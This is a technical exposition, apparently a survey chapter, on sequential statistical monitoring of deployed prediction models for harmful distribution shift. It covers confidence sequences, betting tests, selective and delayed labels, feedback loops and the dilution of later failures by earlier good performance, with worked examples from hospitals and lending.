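CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10-C is a corrupted version of it. For this experiment, the researchers used a larger network that was about 80.5% accurate on clean images, and monitored the miscoverage of prediction sets built from its output.

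The set for an image $x$ contains every label $y$ with $\rho_y(x) \le \lambda$, where $\rho_y(x)$ is the total probability that the network gives to all labels it considers more likely than $y$. The most likely label is therefore always included, and a larger $\lambda$ gives a larger set. The researchers used 1,000 labelled images to choose $\lambda$ so that, with probability at least 95%, the miscoverage on clean images would be at most 10%. They computed $U_S$ from another 1,000 clean images and kept the rest of the test set for monitoring. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, they tried three levels of artificial fog, of which only the heaviest was consistently harmful.

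They then lowered the target miscoverage to 5%, which made the sets larger. Fog now reduced coverage less, but the heaviest level still consistently triggered an alarm. The monitor compares each predictor with its own performance on clean images. If the actual miscoverage on clean images equals the target, the alarm threshold is about 0.18 for the smaller sets and about 0.12 for the larger ones. The larger sets could therefore trigger an alarm at a miscoverage that would have been acceptable for the smaller ones.

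The sets also grew when the images were foggy, as they should when the network is less certain. Monitoring miscoverage does not detect this growth. A predictor that listed all ten classes for every foggy image would have perfect coverage on those images but be useless, so a user who cares about set size would have to monitor that as well.

### A classifier trained on part of a circle

The last of the original experiments simulates a covariate shift. Half the cases form a cluster around the origin, and the other half lie near a circle of radius 1, with random scatter. On both the source and the target, a case belongs to class 1 if its squared distance from the origin is at least 1/2. The outer cases come only from the arc between −60° and 60° on the source, but from the whole circle on the target.

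Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a logistic regression, which separates the classes with a straight line, on 200 source cases. A vertical line between the cluster and the arc works well on those cases. On the target, where the outer cases form a circle, the same line misclassifies about two thirds of them, which makes the overall error rate roughly one third.

With only 100 hold-out cases and a tolerance of ten percentage points, the monitor detected the shift after a small number of labels, in results averaged over 100 repetitions. An increase this large is easy to detect, so the experiment is a weak test of the monitor's power. It is more useful as an example of a failure that retraining alone would not fix. No straight line can separate a cluster from a full circle around it, so after the alarm the user would need a different kind of model.

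### Later tests of the method

The original experiments support the main claim that the monitor distinguishes harmful shifts from benign ones, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers created every shift themselves. Except in the drifting simulation, the shift was present from the first observation, so no earlier period of good performance lowered the running risk. Timans and colleagues similarly criticise the experiments for focusing mostly on one dominant shift that starts at the beginning.

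Their own experiments include more gradual changes. In one, the share of outliers in a stream of images rose by five percentage points every 200 steps. In another, a land-use classifier trained on 11 years of satellite images was tested on images from the following five years. One of their baselines was the plain running average of the losses, which they associate with Podkopaev and Ramdas. It raised too many false alarms. The original method compares a lower confidence bound with the threshold, not the average itself, so this result does not count against it. The baselines also had to detect when the current risk exceeded the threshold, and the running average does not measure current risk.

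Other groups have run the full method, usually as a reference for monitors that need fewer labels. Zhang and colleagues gave it one label per step and started with data on which the model performed well. In one test, they gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 images. The true risk passed the acceptable limit at step 600, and the alarm came at about step 800. In a second test, a language model answered questions that became harder from step 200. The risk passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 530. The delays were therefore about 200 and 250 labels, with a permitted false-alarm probability of 25%, of which 20 percentage points were allocated to the target bound. Reducing that allocation to 2.5 points would increase $\ln(1/\delta_T)$ by a factor of 2.3 and make the delays longer.

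A severe enough change can be detected quickly even after a long period of good performance. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses as a test case a network for photographs of celebrities that performs poorly on men with blond hair. The stream was a random sample of test images for 4,990 steps, and then, within a few steps, it consisted almost entirely of images of blond men. With true labels, the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas detected the change quickly.

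Amoukou and colleagues also applied the method to 7,273 artificial shifts in four tabular datasets, with a tolerance of zero. It raised an alarm in 1,218 of them, or 17%. They counted a shift as harmful only if the monitor with true labels raised an alarm, so the 17% does not measure power, since any harmful shift that the monitor missed would have counted as benign.

Schirmer and colleagues used the labelled monitor as a reference on ImageNet-C, a larger collection of corrupted photographs. As they increased the noise, this monitor detected the violation before the others they compared. They warn that detection delays may still be too long where a late alarm is much more harmful than a false one, and suggest a weaker form of false-alarm control for such uses.

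In natural data, benign and harmful shifts can also look alike from the inputs. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) gives an example from American census data. A model that predicts income had an error rate of 17.1% in California. The average inputs in Washington, DC, and in South Dakota differ from California's by comparable amounts, but the error rate fell to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. With a tolerance of five percentage points, only the shift to South Dakota is harmful.

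Cao also studies how labeling only some cases delays the detection of a failure, which the original experiments left out because they provided a label for every case. Suppose a hospital can check one case in 100 and does so at regular intervals. If the model starts to fail just after a check, 99 cases pass before the next label can provide any evidence. Using earlier labels to choose which cases to check does not remove this wait. Cao proves that the worst-case delay is about $1/b$ cases longer than the minimum with every label available, where $b$ is the share of cases that the hospital can label while the model is performing acceptably.

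## What the guarantee assumes

The false-alarm guarantee holds only if $U_S$ and the sequence $L_t$ keep their stated error probabilities, which depends on the loss, the sampling and the labels. If a condition fails, a bound can be wrong and cause false alarms or missed harm. In other cases, the bounds are correct but describe a different risk from the one the user cares about.

### Bounded losses

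Suppose a loss is zero except on one case in 10,000, where it equals some large unknown number $M$, so the risk is $M/10{,}000$. A hold-out sample of 1,000 cases has a 90% chance of including no high-loss cases, and its losses are then all zero whatever $M$ is. Any finite $U_S$ computed from those zeros is too low if $M$ is large enough, so no method can keep the failure rate at 2.5%. A user who computed $U_S$ anyway, treating the largest loss in the sample as the maximum possible loss, could get a false alarm after a few high-loss cases occurred in deployment.

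Unbounded losses are common. The logarithmic loss is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the predictor gave to the correct label, so it is infinite when $q$ is zero. For regression, Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that the squared error is bounded only if the outcomes are, an assumption that is reasonable for rainfall but may not be for financial losses. Confidence sequences for unbounded data exist, but Chugg and Ramdas note that they require a limit, known in advance, on the variance or some other measure of how heavy the tails are. We cannot infer that limit from the data, for the same reason that we cannot infer $M$ from 1,000 zeros.

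The usual remedy is clipping, or replacing every loss above some value $B$ with $B$. The guarantee then applies to the clipped risk. If a user clips the logarithmic loss at 4.6, the loss is the same whenever the model gives the correct label a probability below 1%. The monitor therefore cannot detect that a model has become far more overconfident if it starts giving such labels a probability of one in a million instead of one in a hundred. A higher $B$ would reveal more of this overconfidence but widen the margins.

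Clipping can also cause an alarm when the full risk has not risen, for instance if moderate losses become more common while extreme ones disappear. This cannot happen with a fixed ceiling, because clipping only lowers losses, so a lower bound on the clipped risk is also a lower bound on the full risk.

### The hold-out sample

The formulas for $U_S$ assume independent draws from the source distribution. Suppose the 1,000 hold-out radiographs come from 100 patients with ten images each, and the classifier gets either all or none of a patient's images right. The sample contains only as much information as 100 independent cases. $U_S$ would lie below $R_S$ about one time in four with the error rate of 0.127 from the two-class example and the margin of 0.025 that suits 1,000 independent cases. The hospital can avoid this by using one image per patient, or by treating each patient's average loss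 as a single observation.

A similar error arises if developers use the same sample to choose the model and compute the bound. Suppose they compare 20 equally good models and keep the one with the fewest hold-out errors. Each model has a 2.5% chance of a bound that is too low. If the models' errors were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of the 20 bounds was too low, and the developers would then select a model with such a bound. Real models tend to fail on the same cases, which reduces this chance, but computing the bound on a fresh sample removes the problem. In both examples, the alarm threshold ends up too low, which causes more false alarms.

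The sample also has to represent the benchmark that matters to the user, and no formula can check this. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), held-out data from the same source as the development data almost always make a model look better than it is in practice. Its example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals had installed. In an outside validation at a large academic centre, the model had an AUC of 0.63 and missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

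A hospital that used a vendor's $U_S$ for such a model might get an alarm within weeks. The alarm would be correct, since the risk is higher at the hospital than on the vendor's data, but it would not mean that anything had changed since installation. The hospital could instead take the hold-out sample from its own first months. But if the model performed badly from the start, the benchmark would include that bad performance, and the monitor would not raise an alarm. Adding a fixed ceiling on the risk covers that case.

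### Drift and dependence in the target data

The target distribution may drift in any way at all, provided that the user chooses a bound made for a moving average. Podkopaev and Ramdas do assume that the target cases are independent of one another. Howard and colleagues need neither independence nor a common mean, because their bound covers the average conditional risk:

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X_i),Y_i) \mid \text{everything seen before case } i\right].$$

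Each term is the current risk at the moment when case $i$ arrives, and for independent cases the average is simply $\bar R_t$.

The two can differ when cases share a cause. Suppose one new scanner in ten is faulty, but nobody knows which ones, and the classifier's error rate is 0.40 on images from a faulty scanner and 0.127 otherwise. Before installation, the expected loss on every future case is $0.9 \times 0.127 + 0.1 \times 0.40 \approx 0.154$. The running risk therefore never exceeds the limit of $R_S + \varepsilon = 0.127 + 0.05 = 0.177$, and the null hypothesis is true. Yet the monitor will eventually raise an alarm at nearly every hospital with a faulty scanner. That is about 10% of all hospitals, which is above the permitted rate of $\delta = 0.05$.

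If the null hypothesis is instead about the average conditional risk, those alarms are correct, because at a hospital with a faulty scanner the expected loss given the record so far approaches 0.40 as errors accumulate. Dependence therefore changes what the guarantee means, usually for the better, since a hospital wants to know about its own scanner. The conditional guarantee also holds against opponents who adapt, such as spammers who study which messages got through.

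Using a bound that assumes a constant mean on drifting data is more serious. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, measured how often such a bound fails. The paper's method uses the predictably mixed empirical-Bernstein sequence to track the difference in risk between a deployed model and a proposed replacement. Balachandran built 715 pairs of models and replayed two drifting streams for each pair, one with a smoothly changing mixture of data and one with abrupt bursts. The test was whether the sequence ever excluded the running average of the difference, which its guarantee does not cover under drift.

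The method failed on 6.4% of the smooth streams and 15.9% of the bursty ones, against a nominal 5%. Even 6.4% is high, because these confidence sequences normally fail much less often than the nominal rate. On 4,290 streams without drift, the same method failed once.

When the risk falls, the lower bound can end up above the running risk, because the confidence sequence gives extra weight to early cases and its weighted average lags behind the running average. If a stream has a risk of 0.26 for the first 2,000 cases and 0.10 for the next 8,000, the running risk at the end is 0.132, but the weighted average is about 0.17 and a typical lower bound is about 0.155.

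A bound that is too high in this sense need not cause a false alarm. Write $\mu_i$ for the expected loss on case $i$ and rearrange the weighted sum:

$$\sum_{i\le t}\lambda_i\mu_i = \sum_{i<t}(\lambda_i-\lambda_{i+1})\,i\bar R_i + \lambda_t\,t\bar R_t.$$

If the weights never increase, no coefficient on the right is negative, so the weighted average is an average of the running risks up to time $t$. Under the null hypothesis, none of those risks exceeds $R_S+\varepsilon$, so their average doesn't either. The weights of the predictably mixed Hoeffding bound never increase, so for independent cases a monitor that uses this bound keeps its false-alarm guarantee under drift. The empirical-Bernstein weights can increase when the estimated variance falls, so this argument does not apply to that bound. With either bound, the lag delays alarms when the risk rises.

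Balachandran's fix is to restart the sequence every 2,000 cases, so that each window covers only its own average. In a follow-up with 429 streams of each kind, 0.01% of windows failed under smooth drift and 6.5% under bursts. Without restarts, the sequence had failed on 6.3% and 15.6% of the same streams. These rates are not directly comparable, because the first pair is per window and the second is per stream, and each stream contained 20 windows. With restarts, an average of 1.3 windows per stream still failed under bursts, so restarting did not solve that problem.

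### Selective labels

The proof also assumes that the observed losses have the same expectation as the losses the user wants to know about. Wrong labels violate this assumption. If 15% of the target labels in the two-class example were wrong at random, an unchanged predictor would appear to have an error rate of about 0.24 and eventually cause a false alarm. Some monitors replace human labellers with learned judges, whose errors are less random. Monitors without labels need further assumptions about their estimates of the loss.

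Labels can also be correct but available only for selected cases. In medicine this is called verification bias. Doctors establish the true disease status only of patients they choose to test, so accuracy among those patients can differ from accuracy among all patients (*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, 2026). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites the same finding for credit models evaluated only on approved applicants.

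For a worked example, take a lender whose model predicts whether an applicant would repay a loan. The lender approves the 70% of applicants whom the model expects to repay, and 5% of them default. It rejects the other 30%, although 40% of them would have repaid. The model's error rate is

$$0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.40 = 0.155.$$

The lender sees only the approved loans, where the error rate is 0.05. Suppose wages rise among the people it rejects, so that 80% of them would repay. The true error rate climbs to 0.275, but the error rate on approved loans stays at 0.05, so the monitor misses the harm.

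The monitor can also raise a false alarm when lending policy changes. Suppose that nothing changes among the applicants, but the lender starts approving half of those whom the model expects to default. The error rate on approved loans rises from 0.05 to 0.112. If the lender had computed $U_S$ from a large enough sample of approved loans, a monitor with a tolerance of 0.05 would eventually raise an alarm.

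Inverse-probability weighting fixes both problems. The lender approves a random tenth of the applicants it would otherwise reject, and divides each observed loss by the probability $\pi_i$ of observing it:

$$Z_i = \frac{A_i}{\pi_i}\,\ell(f(X_i),Y_i),$$

where $A_i$ is 1 if the lender grants the loan and 0 otherwise. Here $\pi_i$ is 1 for applicants whom the model expects to repay and 0.1 for the rest. An error on a loan from the random tenth counts as 10, to stand for the ten similar applicants of whom the lender approved one. The expected value of $Z_i$ is the true error rate, 0.155 before the change and 0.275 after it.

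The weighted losses range from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, so Hoeffding's margin is ten times as wide, and the lender would need 100 times as many applications to restore it. Variance-adaptive bounds widen less, because losses of 10 are rare. After the change, the variance is about 12 times as large as it would be with every label available. With an alarm threshold of 0.23, detecting the change would take about 7,600 applications even with the best possible bets, instead of about 670. The labels also cost the lender money, because it grants 30 extra loans out of every 1,000 applications, and 18 of those default under the original conditions.

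If some applicants have no chance of approval, reweighting the approved applicants cannot account for them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which every case accepted after deployment has the same input and label, so the records contain nothing about the rest. Past loan records usually have the same gap, which affects $U_S$. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) studies how to evaluate a fixed predictor before deployment when the source labels come from a selected subset and the inputs will also shift.

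Very small audit probabilities produce huge weights. To limit this, the production system described in *PinSieve* (2026), which screens content for quality, logs the probability of each audit and clips extreme weights. In a risk monitor, clipping the target weights keeps $L_t$ valid because it only lowers the weighted losses, but harm among rarely audited cases then counts for less. Clipping weights in the source sample could make $U_S$ too low.

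If the probability of labelling a case depends on its outcome, the weights must account for that. Balachandran warns that a team voids the guarantee if it labels a case because a user complained about it. For example, if a team labels only the messages that users report, and users report only the spam filter's mistakes, the error rate among labelled messages is 100% however good the filter is.

Complaints are still useful if the monitor counts every unlabelled case as correct. This can only lower the losses, so $L_t$ remains a valid lower bound no matter who complains. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, apply the same reasoning to counts of successful appeals against content removal. In their hypothetical example, a platform removes a million items with an error budget of 3% and reverses 47,000 removals on appeal. It has missed its target unless more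 than 36% of the reversals were themselves mistakes. However, counting unlabelled cases as correct makes the bound loose. The lender in the example above would record an error rate of 0.035 both before and after the change, and would never get an alarm.

### Late labels

If every label arrives $d$ cases late, the monitor computes the same sequence of bounds $d$ cases later. The delay adds no false alarms, but it delays a true alarm by $d$ cases. A lender with 12-month loans and 1,000 applications a month would decide another 12,000 applications before the alarm.

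This reasoning fails if the delay depends on the outcome. A borrower can default in the third month, but the lender cannot confirm full repayment until the twelfth. If the monitor processed labels in order of arrival, the first ones would all be defaults and could cause a false alarm. The simple solution is to wait a full year before processing each loan's label.

A faster option is to monitor a smaller loss that is known sooner, such as a default within three months on a loan that the model expected the borrower to repay. This loss is never larger than the full one, so a lower bound on its risk is also a lower bound on the full risk. The alarm could come up to nine months earlier, but there may be no alarm if most of the additional defaults happen late in the year. Successful appeals work similarly. On the figures above, the platform would exceed its 3% budget when about 64% of the reversals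 had come in. Agarwal and colleagues show that looking early cannot make such a finding false.

### Outcomes that the model changes

A medical prediction often leads to treatment, and treatment can prevent the predicted event. Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate. Without treatment, 120 of the flagged patients and 40 of the others would deteriorate, so the model would make 120 errors (80 false positives and 40 missed cases), a risk of 0.12. After deployment, doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent half of the 120 events. Those 60 patients now count as false positives, which raises the errors to 180 and the observed risk to 0.18. With a tolerance of 0.05, the monitor may raise an alarm, although the model is as accurate as before and the treatment it prompted helped 60 patients.

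*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes this effect for a model that predicts low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If clinicians respond in time with fluids and hydrocortisone, blood pressure may never fall, and the prediction looks like an overestimate. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this distortion for a model whose true performance stayed constant. When the model's alerts raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, the observed sensitivity was about 40% too low in relative terms, and the observed share of correct alerts was about 65% too low.

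The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose the model predicts death and doctors withdraw care from the 200 flagged patients, 80 of whom would have lived. If all 200 die, every prediction for them is correct, so the observed risk falls from 0.12 to 0.04 and the monitor raises no alarm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients in this way and still rank them well after deployment.

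In both examples, $L_t$ is a valid bound on the observed risk. But $R_S$ describes outcomes that the model did not influence, so comparing $L_t$ with $R_S$ no longer measures the quality of the predictions.

One remedy is to withhold the model's output from a random group of patients, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls a hold-out set. Their outcomes are labels with a known sampling probability, so the weighting from the lending example applies. Ansari and colleagues object that once a model is part of standard care, withholding its output may put patients at risk. They propose estimating how many events the treatment prevented and correcting for them. The correction worked in their simulations, but it assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both treatment and outcome, which cannot be confirmed from the data.

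Another approach is to monitor only untreated patients. They are mostly low-risk, so their overall error rate is misleading. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, therefore compare patients with the same predicted risk. If the decision to treat depends only on the prediction, untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30% represent everyone with that prediction. If doctors also use unrecorded information, the comparison is biased, but a monitor can still detect changes as long as the bias stays constant. The method tests for any change in calibration, so its null hypothesis differs from the one in this framework.

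The method also becomes less effective as doctors trust the model more. In one of the team's simulations, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. A change that mainly affected high-risk patients took much longer to detect, because few of those patients remained untreated.

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways to monitor a model that predicts hospital readmission. A naive monitor that ignored the effect of treatment detected the change fastest when it affected the whole population, partly because observed performance had already dropped at deployment. In some other scenarios, this monitor was one of the slowest. Randomising treatment sped up detection only when the change affected outcomes under the less common treatment, because randomising gave that treatment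 to more patients.

### Models that change

A monitor that follows a changing model, like the one by Schirmer and colleagues, requires each version to be fixed before it is scored on a case. The loss on case $i$ then has a well-defined expectation given the past, and $L_t$ bounds the average expected loss over all versions used so far. Developers can use a label to train the next version once they have used it to score the current one. If they retrain first, the new version may have memorised the label, which would cause the monitor to miss harm.

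Some monitors require a stricter assumption. The calibration method for untreated patients assumes that an outcome is independent of earlier data given the prediction, so Feng and colleagues keep the cases used for updating separate from those used for monitoring. In their simulations, retraining after a large change delayed the median alarm by 80 observations. After a small change, retraining reduced the share of runs with an alarm to below half, often because the model had recovered before the monitor had enough evidence. When they applied the method to a calculator for the risk of nausea after surgery, the fixed version triggered an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated.

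The original $U_S$ remains valid for the original model, and comparing every later version with it limits the total increase in risk. If developers instead compute a new $U_S$ for each version, small increases can add up. With a tolerance of 0.05, five successive updates that each raise the risk by 0.04 would raise it by 0.20 in total, though none would count as a harmful shift.

Balachandran calls this gradual decline bio-creep, a term from earlier work on medical software. Balachandran keeps the chance of ever wrongly certifying an update small by dividing the permitted error probability among all future updates. But a correct certificate means only that the new model is less than $\varepsilon$ worse than the one before it, so ten correct certificates still allow a total increase in risk of nearly $10\varepsilon$.

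## Average risk since deployment and risk at the present moment

The running risk weights every case since deployment equally, so a long period of good performance offsets a later failure. This matters little when the data are bad from the first day, as in most of the original experiments, but a deployed model may work well for years before it fails.

### How good performance dilutes a later change

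Suppose the risk is $r_0$ for the first $t_0$ cases and $r_1$ from then on. After $d$ more cases the running risk is

$$\bar R_{t_0+d} = \frac{t_0\, r_0 + d\, r_1}{t_0 + d}.$$

If $c$ is a limit between $r_0$ and $r_1$, the running risk reaches it when

$$d = t_0\,\frac{c - r_0}{r_1 - c}.$$

In the two-class example, suppose the share of class 1 jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 after $t_0$ cases, raising the risk from 0.127 to 0.260. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the limit is 0.177, and the running risk reaches it about $0.6\,t_0$ cases after the jump. This delay would occur even if every risk were known exactly. The source margin of 0.025 raises the alarm threshold to 0.202, which the running risk reaches about $1.3\,t_0$ cases after the jump.

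After 10,000 good cases, these delays are about 6,000 and 13,000 cases. $L_t$ lies below the running risk, so the alarm comes later, typically after about 17,000 cases with the conjugate-mixture bound. By then the predictor has made about 2,300 more errors than it would have at its old error rate.

Labelling more cases per day hardly shortens the delay, because it increases $t_0$ and $d$ in the same proportion. If the model performs well for a year and then fails, the running risk takes nearly 16 months to reach 0.202, whether the hospital labels ten cases a day or a thousand. The delay is longer for a smaller failure, about $4.2\,t_0$ at a class 1 share of 0.60, where the risk is 0.220. It is also longer if the model did better before the failure. With an earlier risk of 0.087 instead of 0.127, the running risk would take about $2\,t_0$ cases to reach 0.202 after the jump to 0.260.

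A temporary failure may never make the null hypothesis false. If the risk rises to 0.260 for 5,000 cases after 10,000 cases at the normal level and then returns to normal, the running risk peaks at 0.171. The null hypothesis stays true and the monitor correctly raises no alarm, although the predictor has made about 665 additional errors. The same calculation applies to the monitors of Schirmer and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues, which also test the running risk.

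### A null hypothesis about every step

Timans and colleagues test the current risk instead. Write $\mu_t$ for the expected loss on case $t$, given everything seen before it. Their null hypothesis is

$$\mu_t \le c \quad \text{for every } t,$$

and the alternative is that $\mu_t$ exceeds the ceiling $c$ at least once. In the example above, with a ceiling of 0.177, this hypothesis becomes false at the first case after the change, however large $t_0$ is.

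*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) draws the same distinction when comparing two forecasters. Its weak null hypothesis is that the first forecaster has never been better on average up to any time, and its strong null hypothesis is that the first forecaster is no better at any single step. The strong hypothesis implies the weak one. Likewise, if the current risk never exceeds the limit $c$, the running risk can't either. A monitor that controls false alarms for the running risk therefore also controls them for the current risk, and its alarm is evidence that the current risk has exceeded $c$ at some point. The converse does not hold, because the current risk can exceed $c$ while the running risk stays below it.

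To see why, suppose the ceiling is 0.10 and the risk alternates between 0.05 and 0.15, starting with 0.05. The running risk is 0.05 after one case, 0.10 after two and 0.083 after three, and it never exceeds 0.10. The null hypothesis about the running risk therefore always holds, while the one about the current risk is false from the second case on.

Whether an alarm is useful for this stream depends on who bears the errors. A delivery company that pays a fixed sum for each misrouted parcel cares about the total, which is the same as under a constant risk of 0.10, so an alarm would only lead to a needless investigation. But suppose the lower risk is a hospital classifier's error rate during the day and the higher risk is its error rate at night. Patients who arrive at night don't benefit from the lower daytime rate, so the hospital should want the alarm.

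Testing every step can also mislead. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* gives the example of a forecaster who is slightly better than a rival on Sundays and much worse on every other day. A powerful test will reject the strong null hypothesis, which may give the impression that the Sunday forecaster is better overall. Similarly, a model with a risk of 0.05 on six days of the week and 0.11 on Sundays violates a ceiling of 0.10, although its average risk is 0.059. The alarm would be correct, but withdrawing the model would probably be a mistake.

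The current risk seems the better target for deciding whether to keep using a model, because good results last year do not lower the risk for the next patient. The running risk is suited to reviewing past performance, such as whether a vendor has kept to an agreed error rate since the contract began.

An average over a recent window is a compromise between average risk since deployment and risk at the present moment. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (Fang, 2026) compares these options for prediction sets. A single failure that dominates a one-week average hardly changes an average over several months. Fang's methods adjust the sets to keep such averages below a target, but for windows of fixed length this keeps the sets wider than they would otherwise need to be. Fang also proves that, without assumptions about the shift, no method that outputs bounded sets can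 guarantee low miscoverage at every step, because the next outcome can always fall outside a set chosen beforehand. Monitoring is easier because it only requires detecting a violation afterwards. Still, a violation that lasts for a handful of cases makes the null hypothesis false but leaves almost no evidence.

### The test and its proof

Timans and colleagues track a single wealth process, the one for the value $c$:

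$$K_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1 + \lambda_i (Z_i - c)\bigr), \qquad 0 \le \lambda_i < \frac{1}{c}.$$

As before, each bet may depend only on earlier losses. The monitor raises an alarm when $K_t$ reaches $1/\delta$.

The past determines both $K_{t-1}$ and $\lambda_t$, so the only random quantity at step $t$ is $Z_t$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\left[K_t \mid \text{past}\right] = K_{t-1}\bigl(1 + \lambda_t(\mu_t - c)\bigr) \le K_{t-1}.$$

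The inequality holds because the bet is never negative and, under the null hypothesis, $\mu_t \le c$. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\delta$ is then at most $\delta$.

The proof does not assume that cases are independent or have the same mean. Earlier losses may influence later ones, and the distribution may change in response to what the model does. Unlike the betting bound, a single game against a fixed ceiling still has a clear meaning under drift, because high wealth is evidence that the current risk was above $c$ at some time. High wealth does not show when that was, so the risk may have fallen back below $c$ by the time of the alarm.

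### The choice of bet

To make the wealth grow quickly under a violation, Timans and colleagues use an approximation from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas to the bet with the highest expected logarithm of wealth:

$$\lambda_t = \max\left\{0,\; \min\left\{\frac{\hat\mu_{t-1} - c}{\hat\sigma^2_{t-1} + (\hat\mu_{t-1} - c)^2},\; \frac{1}{2c}\right\}\right\}.$$

Here $\hat\mu_{t-1}$ and $\hat\sigma^2_{t-1}$ are the mean and variance of the earlier losses. With a ceiling of 0.10 and a past error rate of 0.15, the formula gives a bet of about 0.38, which is somewhat conservative because the best bet for that error rate would be 0.56.

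The bet is zero when the mean of past losses is below the ceiling $c$, so the gambler loses nothing while the model performs well. But if that mean includes all losses since deployment, the bet stays at zero after the risk rises until the mean exceeds $c$. If losses match their expected values, this takes $t_0(c-r_0)/(r_1-c)$ cases, the same number the running risk needs to exceed $c$. The bets therefore respond to the average risk since deployment, even though the null hypothesis is about the current risk.

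A fixed bet doesn't solve the problem. Timans and colleagues propose a bound on the delay for this case, which they derive from the approximation $\ln(1+x) \approx x$. The logarithm of the wealth is then about $\lambda\sum_i (Z_i - c)$. It falls by $\lambda(c-r_0)$ per case before the change and rises by $\lambda(r_1-c)$ per case afterwards, so the expected delay is roughly

$$d \approx t_0\,\frac{c-r_0}{r_1-c} + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda\,(r_1-c)}.$$

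The first term is the dilution delay again. In the worst case, the model makes no errors before the change, so $r_0 = 0$. Timans and colleagues summarise the result as a delay of order $(\ln(1/\delta) + t_0)/(\lambda\mu)$, where $\mu = r_1 - c$ is the size of the violation.

This is a rule of thumb, since the approximation is only good for very small bets. In the two-class example with a ceiling of 0.202, the best fixed bet against a risk of 0.260 is 0.36. With this bet, the gambler recovers the earlier losses after $1.3\,t_0$ cases according to the formula, but after about $3.5\,t_0$ according to an exact calculation of the growth rates. A gambler who places this bet from the first day therefore does much worse than a monitor of the running risk.

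Timans and colleagues also prove that the test eventually raises an alarm if the current risk exceeds the ceiling at all but finitely many steps. The alternating stream does not satisfy this condition. With any fixed bet, the gambler's wealth has the same average growth as at a constant risk of 0.10, so it tends to shrink. Bets based on the past mean do little better, because that mean settles at the ceiling. The standard bets are therefore likely to miss the violation, although a gambler who knew the pattern could detect it by betting only on the risky cases. That gambler would typically multiply the capital by 10 after about 380 cases, half of them risky.

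Slower alternation is easier to detect. If the risk stays at each level for 1,000 cases and the formula uses only the last 200 losses, the bets become positive about 100 cases into a bad period. The remaining 900 cases are more than enough to multiply the wealth by 10.

### Experiments with images and turbines

Timans and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, each with a ceiling of 0.1 and $\delta = 0.1$. For each task, they monitored many candidate settings of a predictor at once and repeated the run 50 times.

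In the first task, a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs had to flag outliers, which were images of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. It flagged an image when its predicted probabilities were spread too evenly over the classes, and the candidate settings were different thresholds for this spread. Each missed outlier or wrongly flagged photograph counted as a loss of 1. The share of outliers rose in steps over a stream of 1,500 images.

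The second task used the 62-category land-use classifier for satellite images. The researchers monitored the miscoverage of its prediction sets on images from 2013 to 2017, with 365 steps for each year. The miscoverage fell slightly in the second year and then rose sharply.

The third task used about 12,000 recordings from a naval gas turbine whose compressor gradually wore out. A model trained on the healthy state predicted the wear, and the loss was 1 when the true value lay outside an interval around the prediction.

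The table shows the average number of steps between the first violation and the alarm, with one label per step. The last column is for a test that uses the predictably mixed empirical-Bernstein formula without a window.

| Task | All past losses | Window of 200 (365 for satellite images) | Window of 50 | Window of 10 | Empirical-Bernstein test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 563 | 355 | 349 | 394 | 807 |
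| Satellite images | 262 | 239 | 239 | 258 | 324 |
| Turbine | 1,416 | 419 | 394 | 416 | 3,527 |

The wealth test raised no false alarm for any candidate setting in these runs. A plain average of the last 50 losses was faster on the outlier task, with a delay of 77 steps, but its false-alarm rate exceeded the permitted 10% for 71% of the thresholds.

The window helped most on the turbine data, the longest stream, which is consistent with the dilution formula. It made little difference on the satellite images, where the delay was still 239 steps, or about eight months. The empirical-Bernstein test was probably slow because its bets are always positive, so it loses capital while the model performs well. Delays also varied widely between settings and runs. On the turbine data with a window of 50, the standard deviation of the delay was 514 steps, larger than the mean.

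Labeling in batches shortened the delays, measured in steps, but required more labels. With a window of 50, the delay on the outlier task was 349 steps (349 labels) at one label per step and 176 steps (about 1,760 labels) at ten labels per step.

### Sliding windows and the guarantee

Timans and colleagues say the window discards past observations, but do not specify whether it affects only the estimates used to set the bet or also the product $K_t$. Whether the guarantee still holds depends on which they mean.

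If the window only determines which losses enter $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$, each bet still depends only on earlier losses. The proof therefore still holds, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta$. If the window is too short, however, the gambler bets on noise. In the two-class example with a ceiling of 0.202 and a risk of 0.127, the mean of 200 losses exceeds the ceiling by chance about one time in a thousand, but the mean of 50 losses does so about one time in 20. Each mistaken bet tends to reduce the wealth, and these reductions persist in the product, so some dependence on $t_0$ remains.

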